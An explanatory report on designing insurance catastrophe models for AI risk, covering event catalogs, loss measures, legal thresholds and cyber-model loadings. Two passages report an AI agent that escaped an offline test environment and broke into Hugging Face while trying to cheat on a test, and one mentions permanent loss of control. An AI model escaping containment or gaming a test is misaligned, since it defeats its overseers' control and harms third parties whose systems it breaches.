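# Designing a catastrophe model for AI: hazard, vulnerability and exposure

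## How a catastrophe model works and why insurers want one for AI

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that insurers use to estimate what rare, large disasters could cost them. It combines a list of possible events, a rule for estimating damage from an event's strength, a record of the property those events could damage, and the terms of the insurance policies on that property. The output is a range of possible yearly losses with a probability for each. Insurers have long used these models for hurricanes and earthquakes, and more recently began using them for cyberattacks.

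Insurers need catastrophe models because the ordinary way of pricing insurance works poorly for disasters. A car insurer with a million customers sees thousands of accidents a year, most of them unconnected, so it can predict next year's claims fairly well from last year's and base its premiums (the prices of its policies) on the average. But a town may go forty years without a hurricane and then have one that produces a claim on every policy there in one night. Insurers call the risk of many claims from a single cause accumulation risk. An insurer who faces it needs to know the average cost, to set premiums, and the cost of a very bad year, to decide how much capital to hold and how much risk to pass to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

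### The template, with a hurricane

Verisk, an American firm that builds and sells catastrophe models, uses the same framework for all of them. In a simple example of that framework, with invented numbers, an insurer covers two buildings in a coastal town: a wooden house on the shore worth $400,000 and a concrete warehouse inland worth $2 million. The exposure database lists each building's location, value and construction type.

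The event catalog lists the storms that could strike, each with an annual rate. This example has two, a severe storm with a rate of 0.02 (once in 50 years on average) and a moderate one with a rate of 0.1. A real catalog holds a very large number of simulated storms, because no single town has enough hurricanes on record to work from. For each storm, the model calculates the intensity at each building, measured here as the peak gust of wind. A damage function, which differs between wood and concrete buildings, then converts the gust into the share of the building's value lost.

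| Storm | Annual rate | House: gust and damage | Warehouse: gust and damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.02 | 60 m/s, 30% ($120,000) | 45 m/s, 4% ($80,000) | $200,000 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 40 m/s, 5% ($20,000) | 30 m/s, 0.5% ($10,000) | $30,000 |

In symbols, the loss from event i is

Lᵢ = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Dⱼ(I(i,j))

where j runs over the exposed items, Vⱼ is the value of item j, I(i,j) is the intensity of event i at item j, and Dⱼ is the damage function for that class of item, which gives a damage ratio between 0 and 1. Lᵢ is the ground-up loss, the whole loss before any insurance terms. Two similar houses in the same wind rarely suffer the same damage, so modelers usually treat the damage ratio as random, with an average and a spread. That makes Lᵢ random too. The table shows averages.

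The average annual loss (AAL) is

AAL = Σᵢ λᵢ × E[Lᵢ]

where λᵢ is the annual rate of event i and E[Lᵢ] is its expected, or average, loss. For the two buildings this comes to 0.02 × $200,000 + 0.1 × $30,000 = $7,000 a year. An insurer who paid every loss in full and charged less than that would lose money in the long run. For a real figure, Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* (2026) covers insured natural catastrophes worldwide. The estimate rose by about $19 billion in a year, and Verisk's explanation is more building in dangerous places and dearer reconstruction, whatever the weather did.

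An average hides the bad years, so the model also produces an exceedance curve. The chance that at least one event in a year causes a loss above some amount x is

P(x) = 1 − exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ × P(Lᵢ > x))

where P(Lᵢ > x) is the probability that event i, if it happens, costs more than x. Multiplying by λᵢ gives the yearly rate at which event i happens and costs that much. The sum over all events is the total rate of such losses. If events strike independently and at constant rates, the chance of a year with none is exp(−total rate), and subtracting from 1 leaves the chance of at least one. Take the losses in the table as fixed. Only the severe storm costs more than $100,000, which gives 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 2%. Both storms cost more than $25,000, which gives 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11.3%. Doing this for every x traces the whole curve, and the loss with a yearly chance of 1% is the "1-in-100-year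 loss".

The formula assumes that events are independent. If they cluster, the same average rates produce more quiet years and more terrible ones, and the formula no longer holds. The formula also covers only the largest single event of the year. Two moderate storms in one season, at $30,000 each, would cost $60,000 together, so insurers keep a second curve for the year's total loss.

The model applies policy terms last. Under most policies, the policyholder bears the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. An exclusion removes a named cause of loss from coverage. With a deductible of $10,000 on each building, the insurer pays $180,000 after the severe storm and $10,000 after the moderate one. The average annual insured loss falls from $7,000 to $4,600.

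*NatPar* (Assa, 2026), a paper on insurance that pays out on a measured index such as temperature, divides a catastrophe model into four blocks: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms. Modelers can update and check each block separately. That is much of the structure's appeal for a new peril (the insurance term for a cause of loss), because a team can start with a poor estimate of one block and replace it later without rebuilding the rest.

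### The same parts for AI

An AI event might be a faulty update to a widely used language model, or a criminal group's automated attack on thousands of firms. Each event would have a yearly rate and a description of whom it reaches. Intensity would have to be countable at each firm, such as hours without a service or the number of wrong outputs that staff acted on. The damage function would give the share of a firm's income or assets lost at that intensity, and firms that can fall back on manual work would need a different function from firms that can't. The exposure database would record which firms use which AI systems, for what, and with how much authority to act. The policy terms would come from many kinds of policy at once, most written without AI in mind.

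One of four obstacles to building such a model for AI is that the hazard adapts. Attackers who use AI move to whatever the defenders left open, whereas a storm does not change course because a town has fitted shutters. AI systems can also find routes nobody planned for. *Machine State of Mind* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) lists the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among its example incidents and attributes it to an AI agent that got out of an offline test environment at OpenAI.

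There is also almost no loss history. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims that could cost the whole industry around $100 million. That is tiny next to the $171 billion a year for natural catastrophes, and Allianz says AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz adds that some AI losses may be recorded under other categories, such as cyber or product liability, so the true figure is probably larger, by an unknown amount.

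Exposure has no obvious limit. A hurricane can destroy only what is on the coast, whereas one AI model can be in use in every country and industry on the same day. Some of the losses might be more than anyone could pay. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely such an incident is. It does show that a leading developer is not counting on insurance to cover one.

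### Who is asking, and why

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most detailed request for an AI catastrophe model. The paper is about AI agents, systems that take an instruction in plain language, make a plan and act on it with little or no supervision. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures such agents. The other 36 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, the risk modeler Moody's, the AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI, and several universities. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.

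Trout and colleagues want modeling firms such as Verisk and Moody's, and academic groups such as the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, to write formal AI catastrophe scenarios and model how losses accumulate. Each scenario should define its event, estimate the probable maximum loss and the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss, and trace how the damage spreads from one policy to the next. They also want regulators to press for this work. The US Federal Insurance Office already has terrorism insurers model a particular attack each year, and it could choose one that uses AI.

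Insurance normally gets safer as it grows, because independent losses average out. Trout and colleagues argue that this fails when a single loss can dwarf everything else an insurer covers. Each new policy then adds exposure to that loss faster than it adds premium to cover it, so growth makes the insurer weaker. They think insurance for AI agents could follow this pattern, since three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. Insurers usually respond by starting small and learning from claims, but this works badly when the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, because the claims come from systems that customers have already replaced. For now, insurers protect themselves with exclusions and low limits.

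The other argument is that insurers may withdraw cover after a disaster that nobody modeled, adding to the economic damage. They withdrew terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, and the lack of it grounded aircraft and stopped large construction projects until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers retreated in a similar way. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, rightly calls the $100 billion a risk scenario and not a forecast. The estimate of several trillion is even less certain because it relies on an analogy with cyberattack scenarios that the Cambridge centre published in 2014 and 2015.

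### Silent coverage, and the charge of salesmanship

The claim that drew most attention, from Trout and colleagues, is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Coverage is silent when a policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it didn't include in the price. Affirmative coverage explicitly promises to pay for AI losses.

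The nine-tenths figure deserves some suspicion. Trout and colleagues take it from a fact sheet by Aon, which employs three of the co-authors. In the same sentence, they quote a trade article saying that portfolio managers don't know their AI exposure because they have no data. If so, it is hard to see how anyone measured the share. It is much easier to believe that much of the cover is silent, since general liability and professional policies mostly predate AI agents. Laux and colleagues, writing for a different company, also find this, though they give no percentage.

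Some people in the industry think the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times article. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that legal liability had held larger companies back from using AI more widely, and that businesses need to know that someone has quantified the risk. His reply explains why customers might want the insurance but doesn't address the charge that the risk is exaggerated.

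AIUC has a clear commercial interest because it earns money when companies buy dedicated AI cover, which Trout and colleagues recommend. It also maintains one of the four AI standards they compare, a conflict they disclose in a footnote. AIUC is not unusual in having such an interest. The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks* describes a similar warning that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced with a seller of AI insurance.

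Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen gives a more measured assessment in a study summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He judges that insurers can handle operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, along with some liability claims and AI-enabled cyber incidents. Failures that hit many organizations at once and extreme scenarios with little history are much harder to insure. Four databases show reported AI incidents and lawsuits growing by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, but Eling warns against treating those rates as estimates of loss, because more reporting and more use of AI would also raise them. The concern about accumulation therefore does not depend on AIUC's sales pitch, but how much loss could accumulate is unknown.

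### What exists in late 2026

Three kinds of work are called AI risk modeling. A framework sorts the ways losses can arise. A scenario follows one imagined event through to a loss, usually with no estimate of how likely the event is. A probabilistic model has a catalog of events and their rates, which is needed to calculate an average annual loss or an exceedance curve.

*Machine State of Mind* (September 2026) is subtitled as a framework "for Quantifying AI-Driven Insurance Risk", but it contains no rates or modeled losses. It offers six families of AI events, real incidents for each, and a grid on which insurers can mark which of their policies would respond. CyberCube employees wrote it. CyberCube (2026) describes itself as the leading provider of cyber risk analytics, and it would be well placed to sell an AI model if insurers came to want one. According to InsurTech Insights' *CyberCube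 Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6*, 75% of the 40 largest US and European cyber insurers use its analytics. Allianz's contribution of November 2026 is also a framework, and it divides AI losses into four categories. The $100 billion catastrophe in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is at most the outline of a scenario.

Probabilistic models exist for cyber risk. Insurance Insider's *AIR debuts probabilistic cyber risk model* describes one that estimates the likelihood, severity and cost of security breaches and cloud outages. As of November 2026, no insurer, modeling firm or university appears to have published an equivalent for AI, though some may be building one privately. The nearest thing is a change to the cyber models. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* treats the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, as a good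 reason to review how much volatility the company's existing models assume. Such a revision could capture more frequent or more damaging hacking, but it would miss losses that AI causes without an attacker, such as those from bad advice given by a system that is working as designed.

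## Choosing what to count as loss

The loss Lᵢ in the model's formulas needs a unit, and that unit determines what every other part of the model has to record. A model of property damage needs the locations and replacement costs of buildings. A model of deaths needs data on where people are, and a model of lost national output needs data on which industries supply which others. A team that starts by measuring loss in insured dollars and later wants to estimate deaths will have to rebuild its exposure database and damage functions.

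A hypothetical event helps to compare the candidates. A faulty update to a widely used language model leads hospital software to recommend wrong doses and freight companies to misroute goods for three days. Forty patients die, and businesses lose $3 billion in income, of which insurers cover $400 million.

### Insured loss and ground-up loss

An insurer will start with insured loss, $400 million here, because it has to pay that amount and can check the figure against its claims records. But insured loss changes with policy wording. If insurers add AI exclusions next year, the same update will still cause 40 deaths but a smaller insured loss. The total also depends on how insurers categorize claims. Adding up only cyber claims would miss vehicle accidents blamed on AI safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI, both of which Allianz is tracking, according to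 IT-Online.

Ground-up loss, $3 billion here, is a better starting point. A modeler can apply policy terms to it to get the insured loss, but can't work backward from the insured loss to the ground-up loss. The modeler still has to decide whose loss to count. PYMNTS reports that the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries defamed it. If Wolf River wins, the payment is a loss to Google and income to Wolf River. An insurer's model should count the whole payment, but a government's model should count only the loss to the economy as a whole, which is the business that Wolf River lost and no competitor picked up.

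Some losses are only partly due to AI. Allianz has a category for events that AI did not cause but that last longer or cost more because a firm relies on AI and has no fallback. A catastrophe model for AI should count only the extra cost. To calculate it, the modeler has to estimate what the same event would have cost a firm without that reliance, which nobody can observe.

### Lost GDP over five years

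A ground-up total usually includes only the losses of firms that an event hits directly. It leaves out the losses of a supplier that never used the faulty model but lost orders when its customers stopped buying. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, reflects such indirect losses. The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have used GDP to estimate the cost of seven global disasters.

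Their method, as Lloyd's describes it, starts from a projection of GDP over five years without the disaster. The modelers then estimate GDP with the disaster and add up the shortfalls:

five-year loss = Σₜ (baseline GDPₜ − GDPₜ after the event), for t = 1 to 5

In these estimates, the world total for a disaster that spreads, such as a pandemic, is the sum of the countries' losses. For a local disaster, such as a volcanic eruption, the country figures don't sum to the global figure, because the disaster isn't assumed to strike everywhere at once.

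They do this for three severities, called major, severe and extreme, and give each a probability. From these they calculate two summary figures. The weighted average, Σ pₛLₛ ÷ Σ pₛ, is the average loss if the disaster happens at all. The expected loss, Σ pₛLₛ, also allows for the chance that it doesn't. Lloyd's (2023) applied the method to a cyberattack on a major financial payments system:

| Severity | Described as | Probability | Five-year world GDP loss |
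|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 30 years | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 1 in 200 years | 0.50% | about $9 trillion (implied) |
| Extreme | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The weighted average is $3.5 trillion and the expected loss is $140 billion. Lloyd's announcement omits the middle loss, but the other figures imply it is roughly $9 trillion. The average is therefore low because the mildest case is much more likely than the others.

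Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years, but they look like yearly chances. An event that happens once in 30 years has a chance of about 3.3% in one year and about 15% over five. If the probabilities are yearly, $140 billion is an average annual loss, which is also how the Lloyd's glossary labels it. If they cover five years, the annual figure is about $28 billion. Readers need to know which is right before they can compare this result with another peril.

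In the pandemic scenario from Lloyd's (2024), the weighted average loss is $13.6 trillion of GDP over five years. The range is $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of world GDP, and the expected loss is $396 billion. Most of the damage comes from lockdowns and travel restrictions. Lloyd's announcement gives no number of deaths, and on this measure a deadlier pandemic with fewer restrictions could produce a smaller loss. GDP also omits the destruction of a building but counts the work of rebuilding it, and a five-year total excludes any later harm.

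Lloyd's and Cambridge have not published an AI scenario. Lloyd's (2025) called its solar storm scenario, with a loss of $2.4 trillion, the "seventh and final" one, and nothing seems to have followed it by late 2026. Lloyd's also requires its syndicates, the groups that underwrite policies there, to estimate their losses from a separate set of disasters. The 2026 list, in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, includes cyber risks and terrorism but has no AI entry. The Lloyd's Market Association came closest with a survey that asked 144 people, nearly all underwriters, how large various AI losses might be, as described in CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*. They gave professional indemnity, which covers bad professional advice, the highest potential impact.

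### How far lost output exceeds direct damage

The September 11 attacks offer a rough guide to how much an economy loses beyond the initial destruction. Trout and colleagues put the total at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including output lost afterward. Loss of life accounts for $14 billion and property for $42 billion, so the total was 2.7 times the direct damage. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to fear, which changed how consumers behaved, and think the retreat of insurers made it worse.

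Trout and colleagues estimate that about $100 billion of direct damage from AI would lead to several trillion dollars of lost US GDP over five years. Even if "several" means only two, that loss is 20 times the direct damage, whereas the September 11 ratio would give about $270 billion. They can reply that the government stepped in after the attacks and prevented a worse slump. They also point out that the economy now leans heavily on AI, citing an estimate that AI investment alone contributed more than one percentage point of US growth in 2025.

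The multiple looks high but not impossible. In the Lloyd's cyber scenario, the United States bears $1.1 trillion of the $3.5 trillion average loss. If the US share is the same at each severity, the country loses about $3 trillion in the severe case and $5 trillion in the extreme one. So a respected model can produce losses of several trillion dollars, but only for events rated as 1-in-200-year or rarer. Lloyd's does not say how much direct damage those cases involve, so its figures can't be used to test the multiple.

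A halt to AI adoption could account for some of the loss. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain builds up evenly in a $30 trillion economy growing at 2% a year, it adds about $2.6 trillion of output in the first five years. A disaster that cancelled all of it would count as a $2.6 trillion loss against that baseline, even if nobody became poorer than they are today, but as no loss against a baseline without AI gains. Anyone who uses GDP to measure an AI catastrophe therefore has to forecast how much AI would otherwise have added to output.

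An AI disaster could also cause losses by setting off a stock market crash. Sofokleous10's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays a scenario in which confidence in AI collapses, US shares fall by 20%, world GDP loses more than $1 trillion, and US growth in 2027 drops from about 2% to 0.4%. But that crash could happen without an accident. If an AI disaster set off a fall in overvalued shares that was coming anyway, it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to the disaster.

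A $100 billion disaster would probably have to stop AI adoption, crash the markets and scare off insurers, with most of these effects close to full strength, before total losses reached several trillion dollars. A model should treat that as an unlikely, extreme outcome. A modeler would do better to store direct damage and apply the multiple that converts it to total loss as a separate, adjustable assumption, because one terrorist attack and a set of cyber scenarios are too little evidence to narrow the multiple's range much.

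### Deaths, injuries and the value of a life

None of these measures records the 40 dead patients, except through compensation and the work they would have done. Counting deaths directly requires no prices and no economic forecast. Engineers who assess chemical plants and other dangerous sites plot the count on an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. In the notation of a catastrophe model,

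F(n) = Σᵢ λᵢ × P(Nᵢ ≥ n)

where Nᵢ is the number of deaths in event i. It works like the exceedance curve, with deaths in place of dollars and a frequency in place of a probability. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so that one chart can hold accidents with one death and accidents with thousands.

Suppose a plant has two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly rate of 0.01, and the other kills 1,000 and has a yearly rate of 0.0001. Each adds 0.1 deaths a year to the average, but the curve shows the difference between them. The yearly rate of accidents that kill at least a given number of people is about 0.01 for numbers up to 10, then 0.0001 for numbers up to 1,000.

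Regulators can draw a limit across the chart. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has proposed treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. The limit's slope matters as much as its height. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident with 1,000 deaths may happen one hundredth as often as one with 10. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have used the square of the number of deaths, so the larger accident may happen only one ten-thousandth as often. The steeper line reflects a judgment that one huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, and accident data can't show whether that judgment is right.

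These limits were set for a single site with a single operator, and it is unclear what would count as a "site" for AI. If ten developers each met a yearly limit of 1 in 5,000, the industry's yearly chance could be about 1 in 500.

A count of deaths leaves out injuries and gives every death the same weight. Health-adjusted life years address both points. One version, the disability-adjusted life year, adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness or injury, weighted by severity. Someone who dies at 30 and would have lived to 80 loses 50 years, while someone who lives for ten years with an injury weighted at 0.2 loses 2. This measure would suit AI events that injure many people and kill few, but the model would need the ages and medical prospects of everyone exposed. The measure also counts an old person's death as a smaller loss than a young person's, which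 many people reject.

Economists can also put a money value on lives by looking at what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the "value of a statistical life", and US agencies use figures of roughly this size or somewhat higher. The choice of value can change a total considerably. Trout and colleagues give a figure of $14 billion for the lives lost on September 11, or about $4.7 million for each of the nearly 3,000 people who died. Valuing each life at $10 million would raise the total for direct damage from $56 billion to about $72 billion.

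The effect is much larger for a pandemic. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, which presumably includes the value of illness and early death as well as medical bills. That is more than the $7.3 trillion of GDP that the whole world loses in the mildest Lloyd's pandemic scenario. The two pandemics differ, but the gap suggests that GDP would capture little of the harm if AI helped someone release a pathogen.

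### Where others have drawn the line

Legislators have already decided how much harm makes an AI event catastrophic. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with making a weapon. New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds and single-incident requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

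Both laws changed before reaching their final form. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 also had a threshold of 100 people, and that its $1 billion threshold applied to "damage to rights in money or property". The final wording covers fewer financial losses. The faulty update at the start of this section caused 40 deaths and $3 billion in lost income but damaged no property, so it would probably fall outside the final wording unless more than ten other patients were seriously injured.

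Insurers call a loss catastrophic once it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues, who reserve "societal-scale" for losses above $50 billion. They note that many people in AI policy mean something of that size when they say "catastrophic".

Researchers often use an even higher threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts and defined catastrophe by three alternative tests, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Forecasters in a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, considered an event in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.

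| Used by | Money | People | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers, per Trout and colleagues | hundreds of millions of dollars | none | none |
| California and New York | over $1 billion in property | over 50 dead or seriously injured | single incident, listed conduct |
| Saeri and colleagues | over $100 billion | over 1 million dead | civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | none | over 10% of humanity dead | within five years |

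"The chance of an AI catastrophe" could therefore vary widely depending on whether an insurer, a legislator or a safety researcher set the threshold for catastrophe. If a model reports the full curve instead of a single figure, each of them can read off the chance at their own threshold.

### One measure or several

The strongest reason for a combined measure is that people have to make trade-offs anyway. A government may be able to afford only one of two safeguards, one that would prevent $2 billion of damage and one that would prevent 30 deaths. Even if it refuses to put a price on a life, its choice will imply one, and its next choice may imply a different one. Nobody meant the thresholds above as exchange rates, but treating the two in each pair as equally bad would imply very different prices. California's $1 billion and 50 people dead or seriously injured work out to $20 million per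 person, while Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion and a million deaths work out to $100,000 per death.

Separate curves for deaths and property damage avoid hiding a dollar value on life inside a total, so readers who disagree about that value can still agree on the number of deaths. But separate curves don't show which losses happen together. Suppose one event with a yearly rate of 0.01 kills 100 people and destroys $1 billion of property. If two unrelated events replaced it, each at the same rate, one causing only the deaths and the other only the damage, both curves would stay the same, even though disasters would happen twice as often and each would do only part of the harm.

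The event catalog's results should record ground-up dollar losses, deaths and serious injuries in separate columns for each event. Users can derive insured loss, lost GDP and lost life years from these with extra data and stated assumptions. Anyone who wants a single total can choose a dollar value for a life and calculate it. This takes more work than storing one number, but it preserves which harms occur together and lets people change the value of a life without rerunning the model.

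Irreversible outcomes need different treatment. One is permanent loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This might destroy little property at first, so a dollar measure could miss it. The lasting damage to democracy that Saeri and colleagues include is similar. A model can record whether each event leads to such an outcome and report the yearly probability, without putting a value on it.

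Human extinction is the extreme case, and average annual loss fails as a measure of it. At $10 million a life, the deaths of about 8.2 billion people come to $82,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. The $10 million figure is based on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and it has no clear meaning when nobody would be left to pay or receive anything. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Including them could increase the loss without any obvious limit, and an unlimited loss can make the average infinite.

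Even a finite value for extinction would dominate the average annual loss. An extinction risk of one in a million a year would add $82 billion, and one in 100,000 would add $820 billion. No one knows which of those probabilities is closer to the truth for AI, yet the choice between them would change the total more than everything known about outages and hacking. Deaths short of extinction can have nearly the same effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity to AI by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is at least $6.6 trillion in the slow case and $82 trillion in the rapid one. An insurer could learn almost nothing from the combined total except which forecast the modeler had used.

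Average loss is also a problematic measure for extinction. An insurer can balance bad hurricane years against good ones because towns rebuild and storms return. After extinction, there would be no later premiums to offset the loss. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that insuring risks correlated with it might help control those risks.

An exceedance curve can accommodate extinction more easily than an average can, because it doesn't multiply probability by the size of the loss. Modelers can therefore list extinction in the event catalog with a rate but leave it out of the dollar average. They would have to state this exclusion beside the average, or readers might take a modest figure to mean that the estimated risk of extinction is small.

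## A separate AI peril, or adjustments to cyber and pandemic models

Some events that belong in an AI catastrophe model are already in other models. Insurers' cyber models include computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Attackers can now use AI to build worms. A modeler could put AI-built worms in a separate catalog of AI events, alongside faulty updates to AI models and AI agents that exceed their instructions, or keep them in the cyber model and raise the rate of worms there. A mixed model adjusts the events that cyber and pandemic models already contain and uses a separate catalog only for events they lack.

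A separate AI catalog gives the modeler more freedom, but the modeler has to build every event from scratch, with almost no loss history. Adjusting a cyber or pandemic model takes less work because the events are already modeled, and the modeler only has to judge how much AI changes them.

### The loading as a formula

An AI loading is an increase in an existing event's rate, severity or spread. A worm may or may not reach a given firm, so the formula needs a chance of being hit. Let qᵢⱼ be the chance that event i reaches firm j, dᵢⱼ the average damage ratio there if it does, and Vⱼ the value at risk. The expected loss before any loading is

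E[Lᵢ] = Σⱼ Vⱼ × qᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

With loadings aᵢ on rate, bᵢ on severity and cᵢ on spread, the average annual loss becomes

AAL = Σᵢ λᵢ(1 + aᵢ) × Σⱼ Vⱼ × min(1, (1 + cᵢ)qᵢⱼ) × min(1, (1 + bᵢ)dᵢⱼ)

The two minimums cap the chance of being hit and the damage ratio at 1. As long as neither reaches that cap, the event's contribution to the average is multiplied by (1 + aᵢ)(1 + bᵢ)(1 + cᵢ).

For example, a worm with a yearly rate of 2% and an expected loss of $500 million adds $10 million to the average annual loss. Loadings of 50% on rate, 20% on severity and 30% on spread multiply this by 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.34, to $23.4 million, although each loading is a fairly modest judgment.

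It also matters whether the loading is applied to rate or severity. Suppose every such worm costs $500 million. A 50% loading on either one raises the average loss to $15 million a year. But the rate loading raises the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from about 2% to about 3%, while the severity loading leaves the chance at about 2% and raises the loss to $750 million. An insurer with $600 million to pay claims could survive a $500 million loss but not a $750 million one.

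Loadings should differ between events. AI may help criminals write convincing emails, but it does not affect how often a data center floods. A flood might still cost more if firms rely on AI services hosted there, which would justify a loading on severity alone.

A loading cannot add events missing from the original catalog, because their rate is effectively zero and a 50% increase leaves it at zero.

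### How far a cyber model can stretch

Laux and colleagues examine how well AI fits CyberCube's existing cyber catalog. Each event in the catalog has four parts: a threat actor, the actor's tactics, a single point of failure and an impact. A single point of failure is a supplier or component whose failure affects everyone who depends on it.

AI fits easily into cyber attackers' tactics. It makes fraudulent messages more convincing and has helped cut the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw from months to hours. In early 2026, an attacker with little skill used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker relied on AI to find exposed devices with weak passwords, and apparently exploited no flaw in the devices themselves. A cyber model can represent such a campaign by assuming that attacks happen more often and spread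 more widely, and the claims would still mostly fall under cyber and crime policies.

Cyber models can also treat AI as a single point of failure. An outage at Anthropic would resemble an outage at a cloud provider, which these models already include. A flaw in code that AI assistants have written into thousands of programs would also spread in a familiar way. Laux and colleagues accept that existing cyber cover largely suits this kind of event, although insurers know too little about what each firm uses AI for.

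The actor is harder to fit into a cyber model. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was trying to cheat on a test, according to Laux and colleagues. A modeler can estimate attacks by criminal gangs partly from their past activity and the money they stand to make, but the rate of accidents like the Hugging Face breach would depend on how many agents are running, what they have permission to do and how well developers contain them. Cyber policies also distinguish malicious acts from accidents, and that distinction is less clear when an agent breaks into a system because of poor training or weak limits.

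Cyber models fall short for AI most clearly in the impacts they cover. Deloitte Australia refunded part of the cost of a government report, about A$440,000 in total, after GPT-4o generated fictitious citations, experts and a legal quotation. The errors did not involve a hack. A similar error in software that thousands of firms use could produce many professional liability claims at once, and a model built around breaches and outages does not include such an event. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that AI harms do not fit neatly within existing lines of insurance.

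Even so, CyberCube leaves a good deal of AI risk in cyber. Of its six families of AI event, it labels three as new, two as effects on cyber and crime, and one, physical harm, as both.

The case for keeping as much AI risk as possible within cyber models is strong. Cyber models draw on past claims and already record many of the suppliers that firms depend on. Investigators often can't tell whether AI helped to write a worm, so an insurer can check a model's rate for all worms more easily than a separate rate for AI-built ones. A single model also makes shared causes easier to handle. If a cloud provider fails, the ordinary software and AI services it hosts stop together, and two models that treated these outages as independent would miss the combined loss.

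The insurer Chubb describes AI as a multiplier of existing perils and doubts that it creates entirely new categories of claim. The broker WTW takes a similar view in a report, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists six mechanisms that together increase severity, correlation and uncertainty. The formula has a loading for severity, and a spread loading captures some of the correlation. To account for uncertainty, the modeler would have to run the model with a range of loadings.

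But Chubb and WTW include liability and directors' insurance among the lines that AI amplifies, so their argument supports loadings on many different models rather than putting everything into a cyber model. Catastrophe models for professional and directors' liability are much less developed, and for some of these losses there may be no suitable event to load.

According to Homeland Security News Wire, Martin Eling argues in "Understanding AI risk" that insurers can't treat AI as just another form of cyber risk. His examples of how AI can cause losses without an attacker include biased decisions, weak oversight and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. He also points out that many firms depend on the same AI providers, but this is a weaker reason for a separate model because cyber models already deal with shared suppliers.

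Eling's figures on physical harm are more useful. In incident data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), systems without human oversight have more than twice the rate of physical harm of fully supervised ones. This suggests that a catastrophe model for AI should record how much supervision a system has, which a database built for hacking and outages may not include. It doesn't show that supervision halves the risk, because unsupervised systems may do more dangerous jobs.

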